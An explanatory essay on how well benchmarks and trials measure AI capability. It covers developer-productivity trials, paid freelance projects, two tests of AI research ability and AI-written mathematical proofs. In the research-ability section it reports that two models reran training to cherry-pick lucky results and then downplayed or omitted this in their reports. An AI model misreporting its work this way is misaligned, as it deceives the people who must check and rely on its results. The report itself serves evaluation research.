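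A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take equally long by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 20%, but if the developer holds back those two tasks, the trial will find only 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, is consistent with this. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thinks that AI probably did speed up developers by early 2026, but its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

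The first trial's most lasting result may be that developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points. User satisfaction and the revenue it brings in are therefore weak evidence that a tool saves time.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring whether a model can do a whole job. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, from product animations to architectural drawings. An agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to deliver finished work. People then compare this with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good. The agent gets no credit for a partly finished project.

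In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or 6. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, or about 99.

Errors accumulate over long projects, which may help explain such a fast rise. If a project took 20 independent steps, an agent that got about 83% of steps right would complete 2.5% of projects, and one that got about 96% right would complete 41.3%. An improvement from 83% to 96% in a year would look ordinary on a benchmark of short tasks. For the same reason, a very low score on long projects is poor evidence that a model is far from being able to do them. But progress near the top may be harder, because an agent would have to get 99.5% of steps right to complete 90% of the projects.

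In late 2025, a critic could fairly say that models passed tests but could do hardly any paid work. The share of the index's projects that models complete then rose sixteenfold in 13 months, to 41%, which is evidence against the view that the gap was permanent. Leaked answers probably don't explain the rise, because most of the projects are private and people judge the finished work. Progress on the remaining 59% may be slower, since those projects may depend on abilities that are improving more slowly. Developers also now have a reason to optimize for the index, because it appears in launch announcements.

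Other scores can also rank two models correctly but be a poor guide to how much they differ on the freelance projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Opus 5.5 succeeded on about 21% of the freelance projects, and Fable 5.2 succeeded on about twice as many.

A client who uses Claude Fable 5.2 still doesn't know in advance which projects will be among the 41%. If the client can tell a good animation from a bad one at a glance, they can try the model first and hire a person when it fails. But if an architect needs most of a day to check an architectural drawing, much of the saving disappears. Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work to see whether AI could automate the organization, giving six models 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) answer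 "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Two tests of research ability

In October 2026, two studies of whether AI can do AI research seemed to reach opposite conclusions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent method developed by people, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method, and neither had internet access. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results when the problem is already defined.

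| | Owen and Bye | Jaffe and Sherburn |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent a training method | Raise the score on eight set problems |
| Compared with | A successful published method | The best of at least two experts on each problem |
| Computing time per attempt | 3,000 GPU-hours | 40 GPU-hours |
| Who wrote the code | The model under test | Claude Opus 4.8, for models and experts alike |
| Best result | 15% of the human method's gain | 2.3 times as efficient as the experts |

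On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. The method seems to be copied from earlier work. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. Each had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. While it worked, Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out. A person would have to check all such work, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

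Newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, did better but still did not match its results. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty.

In TasteVal, a model or an expert described each experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 programmed and ran it. A model was twice as efficient as an expert if it reached the same score in half the computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only about every 15 months.

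Both studies can be right, because a researcher can be good at improving a score without being good at inventing methods. The whole task in Epoch AI's test was to invent a method, while TasteVal's problems came with a fast, reliable score to improve, and nobody needed a new idea to do well on them. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' TasteVal submissions and found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so the models weren't at a disadvantage for inventing nothing.

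The standard of comparison also differed. Epoch AI compared the models' work with a published method that works, which is one success among many attempts by many researchers. A typical expert given the same assignment might also have fallen short of it. The models differed too, since Epoch AI did not test Claude Opus 5.5. Its test also covered only one research problem.

The same weakness even appears across the studies. In TasteVal, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. TasteVal limited the effect of this weakness by scoring the final submission on hidden data and ignoring what the model wrote about it, whereas Epoch AI's staff had to read the reports and find the inflated claims themselves.

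Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much their result depended on a clear score by hiding the scoring method on four of the problems. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. With only four problems, this drop could be due to chance. The experts had been able to see the scores, so the 0.54 figure is biased against the model. Still, the drop is consistent with models doing best when they can measure their progress.

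Choosing what to study is harder to test, because there may be no right answer. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' judgments of which proposal in each pair was better. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with 77% of those judgments. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%, when guessing would give 50%. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also names creativity and judgment as the main things agents lack, but leaves open how quickly they could gain them through more targeted training.

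AI already seems to speed up research that people direct. METR examined this inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, models can be very useful to people who invent methods, even when the models don't invent any on their own.

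### Proofs that nobody had written

The strongest evidence that AI systems do more than mimic competence comes from mathematics. In 2026 they produced computer-checked proofs that solved problems open for decades. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are

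- determinant: ad − bc
- permanent: ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent look almost the same, but there is a fast way to calculate the determinant of a large table. The proofs show that no comparable method exists for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

A model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had written. It will have learned many standard techniques and earlier theorems from its training data, as mathematicians do from books, but it still had to find a combination that worked. An old paper might contain an unnoticed solution to an obscure problem, but that is not a serious possibility for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on for over 160 years.

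A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results it has already checked. Confident wording can win votes from people, but it has no effect on a proof checker. A checked proof is also much stronger evidence than a passed software test, because it covers every case the theorem mentions. The hidden tests for the SymPy bug try only a few expressions, so a repair can pass them and still fail on others.

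A valid proof is valid even if a thousand attempts failed before it, so trying many times doesn't weaken the evidence. It does weaken the evidence from the best of 27 chatbot ratings, because a rating can be high through luck.

Someone might still mistranslate the theorem into the checker's language, so that the program checks an easier statement, or a proof might rely on an extra assumption. People therefore have to read the formal statement and the list of assumptions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. For famous problems, many experts will read them.

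These results show that AI can solve some extremely hard problems, but not how often it succeeds. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%. That rate is very high for research mathematics, where one solution can be worth thousands of failures, but it would make a payroll system useless. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

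Mathematics also differs from most work because a program can check the results. This helps in training as well as testing, because reinforcement learning needs a grader that can score huge numbers of attempts. No program can confirm that a company chose the right product to develop, and it may take years to find out. Skill at proofs doesn't guarantee skill even at simple tasks, since leading models still sometimes miscount objects in a picture.

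Separate tests are needed to measure how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. METR's November update included two tasks that call for judgment. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful.
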